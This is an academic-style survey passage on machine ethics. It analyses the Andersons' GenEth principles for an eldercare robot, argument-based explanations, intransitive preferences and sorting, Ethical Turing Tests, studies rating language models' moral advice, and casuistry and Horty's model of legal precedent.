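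Tracing clauses to cases is harder than it sounds, because a clause's minimums depend on the negative cases it had to exclude as well as the positive case it covers. In the driving example, the clause about staying in lane covers the driver who weaves in and out, but its minimum of 1 came from a case it had to exclude, in which the driver was already steering round an object. Someone shown only the weaving driver's case could see why the clause exists, but not why its minimum is 1.

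### Actions as arguments

Liao and colleagues thought the existing robot couldn't explain its actions, so they set out to make such explanations formal. They use assumption-based argumentation, a kind of logic in which a conclusion stands unless something successfully attacks the assumptions behind it. Here the assumption is that an action's ethical consequences, meaning its list of duty values, are acceptable. For example, if the consequences of warning are acceptable, the robot should warn.

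The argument for a preferable action attacks this assumption. If the consequences of warning are acceptable, and clause 7 makes warning preferable to charging, then the consequences of charging are not acceptable. The refusal example has four arguments for actions (charge, warn, notify and seek task) and six attacks, one for each pair. The argument for warning attacks the other three and none of them attacks it, so it is the only one that survives.

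A set of arguments is admissible if none of its members attack each other and the set counters every attack from outside. Roughly speaking, an extension is an admissible set that also contains every argument it defends. The refusal has a single extension, which consists of the argument for warning and warning's three attacks. A tie can produce several extensions, though. If the robot with the low battery could neither warn nor notify, charging and seeking a task would attack each other, and each would belong to an extension that excludes the other.

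In their main formal result, Liao and colleagues state that an action can come first in the robot's sorted list exactly when its argument belongs to at least one extension. They also state that if only one action can come first, its argument belongs to every extension. An explanation in terms of arguments would then always support the action that the sort selects, provided that the principle can sort the actions at all, which needs to be examined separately.

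The equivalence also fails when the most preferable action satisfies no duty. Liao and colleagues normally construct arguments only for actions that satisfy at least one duty, which is why reminding and engaging have no arguments. They reason that an action that satisfies no duty must be less preferable than one that does. Suppose the robot could either stand still, with a 0 on every duty, or charge, with the values in the table above. Standing still is 1 better on harm, 1 better on good and 1 worse on readiness, so it is preferable by clause 7, and no clause makes charging preferable to standing still. The sort would choose standing still, but the only argument would be for charging. Constructing an argument for every action would fix this without changing the result of the published example, since reminding and engaging come last anyway.

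Liao and colleagues leave to future work the last step of the Andersons' proposal, which goes from the principle back to the cases. Their system takes each clause as given, so an explanation ends at clause 7. Nobody can use the formal argument to find out which judgements support the clause, or whether the ethicists who made them were thinking of a patient like this one.

### The weighted version

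The program that Baldi and colleagues described in 2025 applies the same kind of logic to nearly the same dilemma, but its assumptions are the ethical principles themselves, "respect autonomy" and "act beneficently". Experts write rules that connect each principle to an action, and the program learns nothing from cases. Without weights, it finds two extensions, one in which the robot gives the medication and one in which it doesn't, and has no basis for choosing between them.

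The weights, 7 for the risk to the patient and 9 for her refusal, are assigned to the facts of the situation, never to the principles. A user can also set an "inconsistency budget", the strongest attack the program may ignore. With a budget of 7, the program can ignore the attacks between the two principles and accept both. The user sees both options and how much conflict accepting both principles involves, which is more open than a sorted list with one winner.

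On the other hand, the comparison of 7 with 9 puts medical risk and reluctance on a single scale, which the Andersons' clauses avoid. This can go wrong, as in the example, where the patient's condition is severe and her mental capacity is reduced. Her reduced capacity raises the risk rating but doesn't lower the weight of her refusal, which depends on how reluctant she is. The program therefore slightly favours respecting the refusal of someone who may not understand it. MedEthEx at least distinguished fully autonomous refusals from others.

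### What an explanation can establish

Philosophers distinguish the reason for which someone acted from a reason that makes the act right. The clause behind a robot's choice is the reason for which it acted. Whether the clause is right depends on the cases, the duty values and how the program generalised, and the formal argument does not cover any of these.

In the driving example, if a car stayed in its lane and hit a pedestrian, its justification could be the clause that prefers the action that is better for staying in lane. The argument would be valid and would accurately describe the car's reasoning. A person would discover that the clause came from an empty road only by tracing it back to the case of the driver who was weaving with nothing ahead of him. The lack of a link between principle and cases is therefore a serious problem, because people are most likely to notice a bad generalisation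 by looking at the cases.

The explanation also has to make sense to the person it concerns. In the opening scene of the Andersons' article in Scientific American, a robot tells a resident that it was fair to give the television remote to somebody else, because he had watched his favourite show the day before. He can dispute that, perhaps by pointing out that the show was cancelled. A patient who is told that his harm differential was 2 can't easily dispute it, even though that value may be the error.

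Liao and colleagues expect people to trust robots more when the robots argue formally for their actions, and they cite research in which justifications changed users' attitudes to a system more than other kinds of explanation did. But a persuasive justification does harm when the clause behind it is wrong, because it makes the patient, or the nurse who might have overruled the robot, less likely to object.

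## Whether the learned relation puts actions in order

A sorting routine skips some comparisons between actions. If warning a patient is preferred to notifying a doctor, and notifying is preferred to charging, the routine may rank warning above charging without comparing the two directly. This is safe only if the learned preference is transitive, which here means that warning is also preferred to charging.

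One action *passes* against another when the principle returns true for the two in that order. The relation is complete if, for any two actions, at least one passes against the other. It is transitive if, whenever a passes against b and b passes against c, a also passes against c. Two actions tie when each passes against the other. One action beats another, or is strictly preferable to it, when it passes against the other but the other doesn't pass against it. A complete and transitive relation divides any set of actions into ranked groups, with ties inside each group and strict preferences between groups.

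Anderson and Anderson wrote in 2014 that a principle can be used to define a transitive relation that divides actions into ranked groups of equally good actions. In an earlier version of the GenEth paper, they stated without qualification that the relation is transitive and can therefore sort a list. In their paper on healthcare robots, they call the result a partial order, which normally allows some pairs to be unranked, but they also describe ranked groups of equally good actions, which leave no pair unranked. They offer no proof that the relation is transitive, and there seems to be no published test of the claim. It needs testing because in 2006 they weren't sure that the relationships between duties would be transitive.

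### Why fitting the cases is not enough

GenEth checks that a principle returns true for each judged pair of actions and false for its reverse, but transitivity concerns three actions at a time. If b differs from a by one list of duty differentials, and c differs from b by another, then c differs from a by the sum of the two lists. A transitive principle must therefore accept the sum of any two lists it accepts, at least when real actions could produce them. GenEth never adds two lists, so it does not test whether a principle is transitive.

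A weighted sum always passes this test, since two positive totals add up to a positive total, but clauses can fail it because many of them allow a limited loss, and these losses add up. Clause 5 of the eldercare principle accepts an action that is at most 1 worse than the alternative at maintaining readiness and no worse on anything else. Take three actions that differ only on readiness, with values of 0, 1 and 2. The action with 1 ties with each of the others, but the action with 2 beats the action with 0.

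The psychologist R. Duncan Luce described this pattern in 1956 with a row of coffee cups, each very slightly sweeter than the one before. A drinker may not care which of two neighbouring cups he gets, yet care a great deal whether he gets the first or the last. He isn't irrational, but like the robot's, his "at least as good as" relation isn't transitive.

### A gap, a tie and a cycle

The ten clauses that Liao and colleagues published for the eldercare robot can fail in three further ways. In the comparisons below, the actions are equal on every duty not mentioned.

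| Comparison | Differentials | Clauses met | Clauses met in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap: help over leave alone | Good 2, autonomy −1 | None | None |
| Tie: charge over seek task | Readiness 3, good −2 | 9 | 4 |
| Cycle: B over A | Readiness −2, good 1 | 4 | None |
| Cycle: C over B | Readiness −2, good 1 | 4 | None |
| Cycle: A over C | Readiness 4, good −2 | 9 | None |

An example of the gap is a resident who is struggling with his shoelaces but hasn't asked for help. Tying them scores 1 on good and 0 on autonomy, and leaving him to it scores −1 and 1. Clause 4 could favor tying them for the extra good, but it allows no loss of autonomy. Clause 3 could favor leaving him to it for the extra autonomy, but it allows a loss of only 1 on good, and here the loss is 2. So neither action is preferred to the other. If helping had been only 1 better on good, clause 3 would have favored leaving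 him alone.

The tie is the one between charging and seeking a task when the battery is low.

Suppose the robot can charge in its corner, wait among the residents in case someone wants something, or go round offering help. Charging scores 2 on readiness and −1 on good, waiting scores 0 on both, and going round scores −2 and 1. Under the learned relation, waiting beats charging, going round beats waiting, and charging beats going round, so the preferences form a cycle.

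These are possible values, not a recorded state of the robot, but they aren't far-fetched. In the published low-battery table, charging has exactly these two values, and seeking a task has −1 and 1. But this is the only cycle of strict preferences among the fifteen actions that combine a readiness value from −2 to 2 with a good value from −1 to 1.

The learned relation does better at ordering the actions in the published tables. In Anderson and colleagues' table for the moment when a medication falls due, the clauses rank all six actions strictly: remind, seek task, charge, engage, warn, notify. That table and Liao and colleagues' two tables for the refused medication give 45 comparisons in total, of which 44 are strict and one is the tie. This is encouraging, but the tables cover only three of the situations that the robot could meet.

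The first two comparisons in the cycle have the same differentials, so the principle has to treat them alike. But an ethicist might let the robot give up spare charge to be of some use and still object to it draining its battery completely.

### What a sort does with such a relation

Liao and colleagues don't say which sorting routine the robot uses, but GenEth is written in Common Lisp. LispWorks' *Function SORT, STABLE-SORT*, which documents that language's standard routine, specifies that the comparison should return true only if the first item comes strictly before the second. If the comparison returns false for two items in either order, the routine treats them as equal. If the comparison doesn't represent a total order, the routine still finishes and keeps every item, but the items "will be scrambled in some unpredictable way".

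The eldercare principle breaks the first requirement whenever two actions tie, because it then returns true in both directions. A programmer can easily fix this by making the routine test for strict preference instead. The routine will then treat both ties and gaps as equality.

The repair doesn't help with the cycle. Insertion sort takes the actions in their starting order and moves each one up the list until it reaches one it doesn't beat. If the starting order is charge, wait, go round, then waiting moves above charging. Going round doesn't beat charging, so it stays at the bottom and is never compared with waiting. The robot therefore waits, although going round beats waiting. For any starting order, the top action is whichever of the first two beats the other, so each action comes out on top in two of the six possible orders.

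A sort can go wrong even without a cycle. Suppose the three actions that differ only on readiness start in the order 0, 1, 2. No action is strictly preferable to the one just above it, so nothing moves, and the robot performs the action with 0 even though the action with 2, at the bottom of the list, is strictly preferable. The robot's choice would then depend on the order in which a programmer happened to type in the actions.

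A robot that continues its current action unless another is strictly preferable stays steady when actions are tied. If the preferences form a cycle, the same rule makes it keep switching, because another action is always strictly preferable. The robot would leave its charger to wait, stop waiting to start its round, and break off its round to charge, at least until the battery level changed the values.

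### Whether the formal arguments still match

The cycle also tests Liao and colleagues' claim that an action comes first in the sorted list if and only if it has an argument in some extension. If all three actions get an extra 1 on honouring commitments, the differentials stay the same, but each action is sure to have an argument.

The argument for waiting now attacks the one for charging, going round attacks waiting, and charging attacks going round. Only going round could defend charging against waiting, but charging attacks going round. The same is true of the other two arguments, so no extension contains an argument for any action.

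Which actions can come first depends on how an ordering is defined. In their worked example, Liao and colleagues write an ordering as a chain in which each action passes against the next. The cycle has three such chains, each with a different action at the top, so all three actions can come first and none is justified. Their proof assumes that the first action passes against all the others, which follows from the chain only if the relation is transitive. If the definition of an ordering included that assumption, the equivalence would hold for the cycle, but only because no action could come first. The robot's sort would still return an action.

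The gap causes a problem under either definition. The arguments for helping with the shoelaces and for leaving them alone don't attack each other, so the only extension contains both, and the robot has a formal justification for two incompatible acts. Neither act can come first, since neither passes against the other. Liao and colleagues criticise a rival approach for assuming that moral values form a total order, but they make much the same assumption about actions.

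### Cycles in morality itself

Perhaps the principle is intransitive because morality is. The philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have argued that A can be better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, all things considered.

Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, describes one of Rachels's examples. Option A is a year of excruciating agony, B is two years of slightly less intense pain, C is four years of slightly milder pain still, and so on to Z, which is more than 33 million years of something like a fading mosquito bite. To many people, each option seems better than the next, because a slight relief doesn't make up for doubling the duration, yet Z seems better than A.

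Temkin explains such judgements partly by saying that quality can trump quantity. In *Rethinking the Good*, he agrees that fifty people suffering from a severe psychosis would be worse than practically any number catching a slight cold. Rachels (1998) lists three kinds of moral principle that Temkin uses to challenge transitivity. One kind allows the factors that matter in comparing A with C to differ from those that matter in comparing A with B or B with C. The other two are principles of limited scope and principles on which a large enough difference in degree becomes a difference in kind.

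The robot's cycle fits the first description well, because extra good decides the first two comparisons, through clause 4, and readiness decides the third, through clause 9. The cycle fits another of Temkin's ideas less well. Voorhoeve (2013) reports in *Vaulting Intuition* that Temkin thinks the goodness of a distribution of benefits and harms can depend on what one compares it with. The robot's duty values, however, are fixed before it compares anything, and only the deciding clause varies from pair to pair.

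In the best-known reply, John Broome holds that transitivity is part of the logic of comparatives. If one plank is longer than a second and the second is longer than a third, the first must be longer than the third, and on his view the same goes for "better". Temkin grants that one sense of "better than" is transitive, but says there is also an important normative relation that need not be.

Nebel tries to show that this retreat isn't enough. He describes a series of options that starts with about 100 million years of mild pleasure plus a year of agony and ends with three years of ecstasy plus 33 million years of mild pain. Each option seems worse than the one before, yet the last seems better than the first. Someone who shares Temkin's intuitions should also call the first option bad overall and the last one good. But anything worse than a bad thing is surely bad, so every later option,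 including the last, must be bad too. To keep the cycle, one has to say that a good thing can be worse than a bad one, or that nothing is good or bad at all. Nebel thinks it more sensible to give up one of the judgements that created the cycle. He tentatively suggests that these series resemble the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap.

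Nebel's argument seems strong for outcomes. It applies less well to the robot, whose principle only compares actions and never classifies any as good or bad.

Alex Voorhoeve's diagnosis fits the robot better. He argues in *Heuristics and biases in a purported counter-example* (2008) that people produce these cycles by a shortcut called similarity-based decision-making. When two options are nearly alike in one respect, people ignore it and decide by the other. He concludes that we should distrust the resulting preferences. Under clause 4, the robot similarly ignores a loss of readiness of up to 3 and decides by the good, so two losses that it ignores separately can add up to one large enough to count.

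The method therefore seems to be at fault in the robot's case. Temkin and Rachels start from comparisons that people have considered and find hard to give up, but GenEth's cases contain only two actions each, so no ethicist had to consider charging, waiting and going round together. If ethicists did judge the three pairs in a cycle and stood by their verdicts, the clauses could represent the result and a weighted sum couldn't. Anyone persuaded by Temkin should count that in the Andersons' favour. The robot would still have to choose an action, though, and as Nebel notes, every option in a cycle has a better alternative.

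### Actions that have no ranking

Philosophers take gaps more seriously than cycles. Many think that two options can be unequal without either being better. Ruth Chang calls some of these options "on a par", which she considers a fourth way of comparing things, alongside better, worse and equal. Others say that the options can't be compared.

The usual argument relies on a slight improvement to one option. If a career in law and a career in music were exactly equal, an extra hundred pounds a year in law should make law the better career. The extra money makes no difference to most people torn between the two, so the careers weren't equal.

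The robot's gap behaves in the same way. Suppose a second way of tying the shoelaces scores 2 more on readiness, perhaps because it keeps the robot near its charger. It beats the first way by clause 5, but no clause ranks it above or below leaving the resident alone. If the starting order is the first way, then leaving him alone, then the second way, a sort that treats gaps as equality can leave the first way on top, even though the second is better.

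GenEth's output is not good evidence of parity between actions, because the system can't record a verdict that neither action is preferable. Clause 3 stops at a loss of 1 on good, most likely because that minimum was enough for the cases at hand and nobody entered one with a larger loss.

### Choosing from an imperfect order

The simplest remedy is to stop sorting the actions and choose one that no other action beats. The economist Amartya Sen calls such an option maximal, and distinguishes it from a best option, which is at least as good as every other. A donkey that can't rank two haystacks has no best haystack, but both are maximal, and eating either is much better than starving.

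A robot with six actions has only 15 pairs to check, so it can easily find every action that nothing beats. If it chooses only from these, it never selects the action with 0 on readiness when one with 2 is available, whatever the starting order. Many cycles also stop affecting the choice. For example, when a patient has refused a medication he needs, warning him beats every other action, so a cycle among the others would not matter.

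The rule gives no answer when every action is beaten, as in the cycle on its own. One could then treat the whole cycle as a tie. This suggests a charitable reading of the claim that a principle "can be used to define" a transitive relation, in which one action ranks at least as high as another whenever a chain of passes leads from the first to the second. The new relation is always transitive, but it loses useful information. The readiness values of 0, 1 and 2 form such a chain in both directions, so all three actions become equal even though one beats another outright. It seems best to use the new relation only in the rare case where every action is beaten.

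Another approach is to look for the ranking that respects the most comparisons, even if it violates some. In *Learning to Order Things*, Cohen, Schapire and Singer (1999) measure how well a ranking agrees with a learned preference by adding up, over every pair of items, how strongly the preference favors the higher-ranked one. On the robot's cycle, three rankings each respect two of the three comparisons, so the method doesn't choose between them. If the preferences had different strengths, it would choose the ranking that violates only the weakest, but a principle returns only true or false, not a strength.

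None of these rules makes up for a missing case. Sen's would still let a car that followed GenEth's driving principle hit the pedestrian.

Asking an ethicist for more verdicts is therefore the more important remedy. GenEth already prompts its users for new cases, but Anderson and Anderson describe no search for cycles. Such a search would be easy for the eldercare robot. Six actions in each of 1,024 situations make 15,360 pairs, which a computer could check in moments. The designers would then have a list of every tie, gap and cycle that the robot could meet under its current values.

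The ethicist's answer may affect cases she did not have in mind. Suppose she decides that the robot should wait among the residents rather than go round when its battery is nearly flat. This removes the cycle. But going round and waiting differ by the same amounts as waiting and charging, so the new principle must also make charging preferable to waiting, and the robot will stay in its corner charging a battery that is already half full. If she objects to that too, GenEth will report a contradiction, and she will have to widen the range for readiness or add a feature for the risk of running out of power.

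Designers could also require transitivity from the start. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) contrasts two ways of learning preferences. One learns a score for each option and compares the scores, which guarantees a transitive order. The other learns directly which of two options people prefer, as GenEth does. The second can represent intransitive preferences, but it needs a lot of data to learn transitivity when the preferences are transitive. The Andersons have so few agreed cases that they can hardly expect GenEth to learn transitivity from them.

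Some learners consider only proper rankings. *The complexity of unsupervised learning of lexicographic preferences* (2022), for instance, defines a preference relation as total and transitive before any learning begins. A lexicographic order can't cycle, but it takes attributes strictly in order of importance, so it is as rigid as the fixed order of driving duties that put harm first.

GenEth could keep its clauses and reject any principle that accepts two lists of differentials but not their sum. A principle that accepts a loss of 2 on readiness for a gain of 1 on good would then have to accept a loss of 4 for a gain of 2. This requirement comes close to setting a fixed rate of exchange between duties, and the Andersons adopted clauses to avoid such a rate. They would probably do better to check for cycles in the situations the robot can actually face, since a cycle does no harm if its actions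 are never all available at once.

Transitivity also doesn't guarantee that the chosen action is good. One of the weighted sums that fit all six driving cases ranks every possible action without gaps or cycles, but a car that follows it stays in its lane and hits the pedestrian.

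## Testing a learned principle against people's answers

Anderson and Anderson tested whether GenEth's principles give good answers by presenting dilemmas to ethicists and counting how often the ethicists chose the same action as the system. They called this an Ethical Turing Test. Alan Turing had proposed in 1950 to judge a machine's intelligence by its answers, which avoided the dispute about how to define intelligence, and they wanted to avoid a similar dispute about "ethical". A machine passes if a "significant number" of its answers match the ethicists', but Anderson and Anderson don't say how many that is.

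The test had 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains in which GenEth had learned a principle: medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. GenEth had learned from 17 of the dilemmas, and the other 11 were new. Six of the eight driving questions were training cases. In one of the two new ones, the driver is mildly exceeding the speed limit. In the other, he is alone, there is a hay bale ahead, and he starts to brake, with no mention of a vehicle behind him.

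Five ethicists each answered 28 dilemmas, and 123 of their 140 answers (88%) matched the system's. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who matched it on all 28. The other four matched it on 25, 25, 24 and 21 dilemmas (89%, 89%, 86% and 75%). At least three of the five agreed with the system on every dilemma, and all five agreed with it on 17.

### How far the ethicists agreed with one another

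The principles came from cases that the project's ethicist had worked on, so leaving out that person's answers makes the comparison fairer. The other four matched the system on 95 of 112 answers, or 85%.

The published totals also show how those four divided. Seventeen answers differed from the system's, spread over 11 dilemmas, with at most two on any one dilemma. Five dilemmas must therefore have had one dissenter and six must have had two. The project's ethicist was not among the dissenters.

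| Dilemmas | All five ethicists, for and against the system | The four outside ethicists |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 5–0 | 4–0 |
| 5 | 4–1 | 3–1 |
| 6 | 3–2 | 2–2 |

No set of answers could have matched these four ethicists more than 85% of the time. GenEth sided with the majority on every dilemma that had one, and when the ethicists split evenly between two answers, either answer matches two of them. Assuming each question had two possible answers, pairs of ethicists agreed with each other only 77% of the time on average, less often than they agreed with GenEth.

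On six of the 28 dilemmas, the project's ethicist broke a 2–2 tie among the other ethicists, which weakens Anderson and Anderson's claim that the majorities on all 28 show a consensus. The ties also suggest that the Andersons would not want a machine to decide these six questions, but a test that only counts matches gives a machine no credit for leaving them undecided.

The ethicists disagreed most about patients who refuse treatment. The Andersons find this reassuring, because the domain is ethically sensitive and people are less likely to expect a machine to work there. But this is also MedEthEx's domain, and the Andersons' proof that fixed weights can't reproduce ethical judgements relies on four verdicts from it. If the ethicists had reversed the verdict on either the religious refusal or the man who denied having cancer, a weighted sum with positive weights would have fitted all four.

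### Old cases, new cases and right answers

GenEth's principles reproduce every training case, so the system's answers to the 17 old dilemmas were certain in advance. The outside ethicists' answers to those dilemmas test the training cases, by showing whether other experts accept the verdicts GenEth learned from. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that MedEthEx needs one definite verdict for each case and can't learn from two trainers who disagree, so it only approximates what its own trainer would advise. GenEth has the same limitation, and the fall from 100% for the project's ethicist to 85% for the others gives a rough idea of how much it matters.

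Only the 11 new dilemmas test whether the principles extend beyond their cases. A majority agreed with the system on all 11, which is encouraging, but 11 is a small sample. A principle that matched the majority on only three in four new dilemmas on average would still match it on all 11 about one time in 24. The overall score mixes old and new questions, so by itself it is compatible with anything from 61% to 100% agreement between the system and the outside ethicists on the new ones.

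The choice of new dilemmas also matters. The published driving principle has the car take control even for mild speeding. If the system gave that answer in the test, at least three ethicists agreed with it, so the clause may be less of a mistake than it looks. But both new driving questions closely resemble training cases, and all eight driving cases are about whether to take over from a driver. None involves a choice between swerving out of the lane and hitting a pedestrian. The principle doesn't favor either action there, and even a perfect score would not have revealed that tie.

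The test can show that the verdicts are right only if we assume that what most ethicists think is right. If the five ethicists shared a mistake, GenEth would learn it from the cases, and the test would then count it as correct. This is a practical worry because studies have found that order and wording affect philosophers' judgments. The test is therefore some evidence that the principles extend to similar dilemmas, but weak evidence that their verdicts are correct.

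Anderson and Anderson expected to raise the score just by rewording the questions to reflect the ethical features "more pointedly". This would be fair if an ethicist had misread a question, for instance by imagining a passenger in a car that had none. But if she had noticed something important that the duty values leave out, the new wording would unfairly steer her away from the system's mistake. The Andersons could have distinguished these cases by asking the ethicists for duty values as well as verdicts. If an ethicist's values match the system's but her verdict doesn't, the fault is in the principle or in her judgement, and rewording won't help.

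### The objection to moral Turing tests

The Andersons credit the idea to Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser, who in 2000 proposed a Turing test about morality. A judge compares a person's and a machine's answers to moral questions, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues explain in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024) that a machine could fail this test by giving noticeably better answers than the person. Allen, Varner and Zinser therefore suggested a comparative version, in which the judge decides whose answers are more moral and the machine passes if it does at least as well as the person.

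Arnold and Scheutz (2016) argue in *Against the moral Turing test* that such tests are not enough to evaluate an autonomous system. A machine that imitates people may deceive its judges, and one that gives the same answers as people may have reasoned badly or not at all. They prefer verification, which means designing the system so that its decisions follow from explicit norms that people can inspect.

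The complaint about deception doesn't apply to the Andersons' test, since GenEth doesn't impersonate anyone, but the complaint about reasoning does. A program containing only a list of GenEth's 28 answers would also have matched 123 of 140. Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, add that these tests examine how well a machine talks about morality, whereas morality is mainly about what one does. A multiple-choice test has the same weakness, because a principle can pass it without any robot acting on it.

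The best reply is that verification needs something like the Andersons' test. GenEth's clauses are already explicit, so engineers could verify that a car follows them, but a car that follows them is indifferent between swerving and hitting the pedestrian. To learn that this is a bad norm, somebody has to compare what it implies with people's judgements about particular cases. Dilemmas that the machine has never met also provide some evidence about its reasoning, since a list of stored answers would be useless for them.

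Bohn (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, goes further and defends the test as a good sufficiency test, in which a machine that passes acts morally, but one that fails might do so too. This is hard to believe of a test with 28 multiple-choice questions, most of which the machine was trained on, though it may be plausible for a long and thorough examination.

### Ratings of language models

Aharoni and colleagues knew of no systematic trial of Allen's two tests before their own. They used GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that writes answers in ordinary prose and doesn't need anyone to enter duty values. GPT-4 and 68 undergraduates explained why each of ten acts was or wasn't wrong. Some were serious, like robbing a man at gunpoint, and others only broke a convention, like wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. The researchers picked the best student answer for each act but used GPT-4's first answer.

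A final sample of 286 American adults compared the two answers for each act before learning that a machine had written any of them. On average, they agreed with GPT-4's answer on about two more of the ten acts than with the student's, and judged it more intelligent on about three more. They also thought its author more virtuous and trustworthy, though no more compassionate. By these ratings, GPT-4 passed the comparative test. Participants then learned that a computer had written one answer in each pair, and 80% of them identified it more than half the time, so GPT-4 failed the original test.

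Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognized GPT-4 by the quality of its answers. But 70% of participants mentioned word choice as a difference, and 70% mentioned length (GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters and the students' 324). A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the high ratings to style. In the example that Aharoni and colleagues print, the student and GPT-4 both call the robbery wrong, so raters could compare only the explanations, which doesn't show whether GPT-4 decides well.

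*Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (Terwiesch and Meincke, 2023) uses a harder standard of comparison, the advice of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times column "The Ethicist". Online participants, business students and a panel of ethics experts rated the usefulness of his advice and GPT-4's. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the researchers used 20 published dilemmas and showed GPT-4 one example of Appiah's writing to reduce differences in style. They also found that people trusted the model's guidance more as they saw more of it.

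*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues) reports a larger comparison with a later model, GPT-4o. In the study, 900 Americans rated GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. The Decoder notes that there was no significant difference in how nuanced the advice seemed. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that such studies should be treated with some skepticism, given how difficult the column's dilemmas are.

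Marcus's point seems right. When a dilemma has no agreed answer, nobody can check whether the raters preferred the better advice or the more persuasive advice. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models, and newer ones might well get higher ratings, but those ratings would be just as hard to interpret. The Andersons' small test has an advantage here because their ethicists chose an action for themselves, so the system couldn't persuade them with good prose. But the later studies have many more raters and include a human competitor, which the Andersons' test lacks. It would have been useful to know how often a nurse or a driving instructor matched the same five ethicists.

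Some studies compare the models' verdicts directly with people's. *The Moral Turing Test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2024) found that people and models both tended to reject utilitarian choices in complex dilemmas, but that a personal framing affected the models more. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) discusses a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios had a correlation of 0.95 with people's. A correlation only measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together, so a high one doesn't show that the ratings match. If people rate three acts −1, 0 and 1 and a model rates them −3, 0 and 3, the correlation is 1.

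This happens in practice. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study that compared two OpenAI models' ratings of 60 situations with those of 940 people. The correlation was again high, but the models' ratings differed clearly from people's in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate bad actions as worse than people did, and good and neutral ones as better.

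Such exaggeration would matter if someone used a language model to fill in the duty values for a learned principle. In MedEthEx's case of a patient who refuses a drug that would only ease a virus's symptoms, the right answer is to accept the refusal. Trying again is 2 better on benefit and 2 worse on autonomy. If a model doubled the difference in benefit, the differentials would match those of the depressed patient who refuses surgery on his face, and MedEthEx would wrongly advise the worker to try again.

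## Deciding by precedent without a general principle

People used judged cases to settle moral questions long before programs could turn those cases into clauses. Casuistry, as Anderson and Anderson define it, avoids principles and answers a new dilemma by drawing parallels with earlier cases on which people agree. Today people mostly use the word as an insult for clever arguments that excuse whatever somebody wants to do. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin tried to restore the method's reputation in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). In the 1970s both had worked with an American commission on the ethics of research on human subjects, whose members held very different moral and religious views. They mostly agreed about which experiments were acceptable, but disagreed about why.

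The Andersons rely on much the same observation, but they use the agreement to find a principle and then decide new cases by the principle alone. When a patient refuses a drug, a casuist would instead compare the case with a clear one, perhaps that of the man who refused an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs, and ask whether the two differ in any way that matters.

### Programs that work from likeness

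Bruce McLaren's SIROCCO (2003) is close to traditional casuistry. Its cases are decisions in which the ethics board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers cites the society's code of ethics and often earlier decisions. A user describes a new dilemma as a series of events in a restricted vocabulary. SIROCCO finds old cases in which similar events happened in a similar order, and lists the cases and parts of the code that are probably relevant. In McLaren's tests, it was better than ordinary text search at predicting what the board had cited.

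SIROCCO retrieves rules and past cases relevant to a dilemma but does not decide what to do. If an engineer has promised a client confidentiality and then finds that the client's building is unsafe, it might retrieve the rules about public safety and confidentiality, along with some cases in which the board weighed the two against each other. This would help an engineer who has time to deliberate, but a robot would still need a way to choose an action.

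Marcello Guarini (2006) trained a neural network to classify acts of killing or letting die as acceptable or unacceptable, given a motive and a consequence. Guarini was testing a suggestion by the particularist Jonathan Dancy that such networks might show how people can judge cases without principles. The network gave plausible answers to many cases outside its training set, though nobody had programmed a moral principle into it. But Guarini concluded that this accounts for only part of moral thinking. People also change their minds about cases, and Guarini argued that principles best explain these changes.

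Anderson and Anderson object that case-based reasoning "would not produce the distillation we are seeking", meaning an account of what is ethically relevant and how those things are related. The objection has some force, because any two cases are alike in countless ways. Two patients may refuse the same heart drug on the same evening, one after thinking it over and the other because he believes it is poison. A program that compared drugs and times would treat the two cases as nearly identical. Somebody has to tell the program that understanding matters and the time of day doesn't, and that is already part of a principle. A record of cases could include this if whoever decided each case also stated the reason.

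### Horty's model of precedent

Judges in common-law countries have kept such records for centuries. John Horty, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, observes in *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent* (2011) that law students learn to argue from precedent fairly easily, but that the logic behind it has been much harder to state. Earlier decisions have to constrain later courts and still leave them some freedom, and Horty has developed a model of how they can do both.

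In the model, each factor in a situation favours one of two outcomes. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) writes a case as a triple (s, X, x), where s is the set of all factors present, X is the reason, and x is the outcome. The reason consists of one or more factors in s that favour x and that the judge considers sufficient, together, to outweigh the factors favouring the other outcome. It can leave out other factors that favour x.

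The decision ranks X above every set of opposing factors in s. It also ranks any larger reason that contains X above them, since more support for an outcome can't weaken the case for it. A collection of cases is inconsistent if it ranks each of two opposing reasons above the other. A new decision is allowed if adding it leaves the collection consistent.

Two decisions with opposite outcomes contradict each other if and only if the reason for each was also present in the other case.

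### Four refusals

Suppose a patient in a care home refuses a drug, and a robot can either notify a doctor or accept the refusal. Three factors favour notifying: missing the dose is dangerous, nobody will see the patient before morning, and the patient also refused yesterday. Two factors favour accepting: the patient understands what refusing means, and the drug causes nausea. A nurse has already decided two patients' cases, Adam's and Beth's.

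| Patient | For notifying | For accepting | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Danger, alone until morning | Understanding | Notify | Danger |
| Beth | Refused yesterday | Understanding, nausea | Accept | Understanding |
| Carl | Danger, refused yesterday | Understanding | Must be to notify | Must include danger |
| Dora | Danger | Understanding, nausea | Open | Open |

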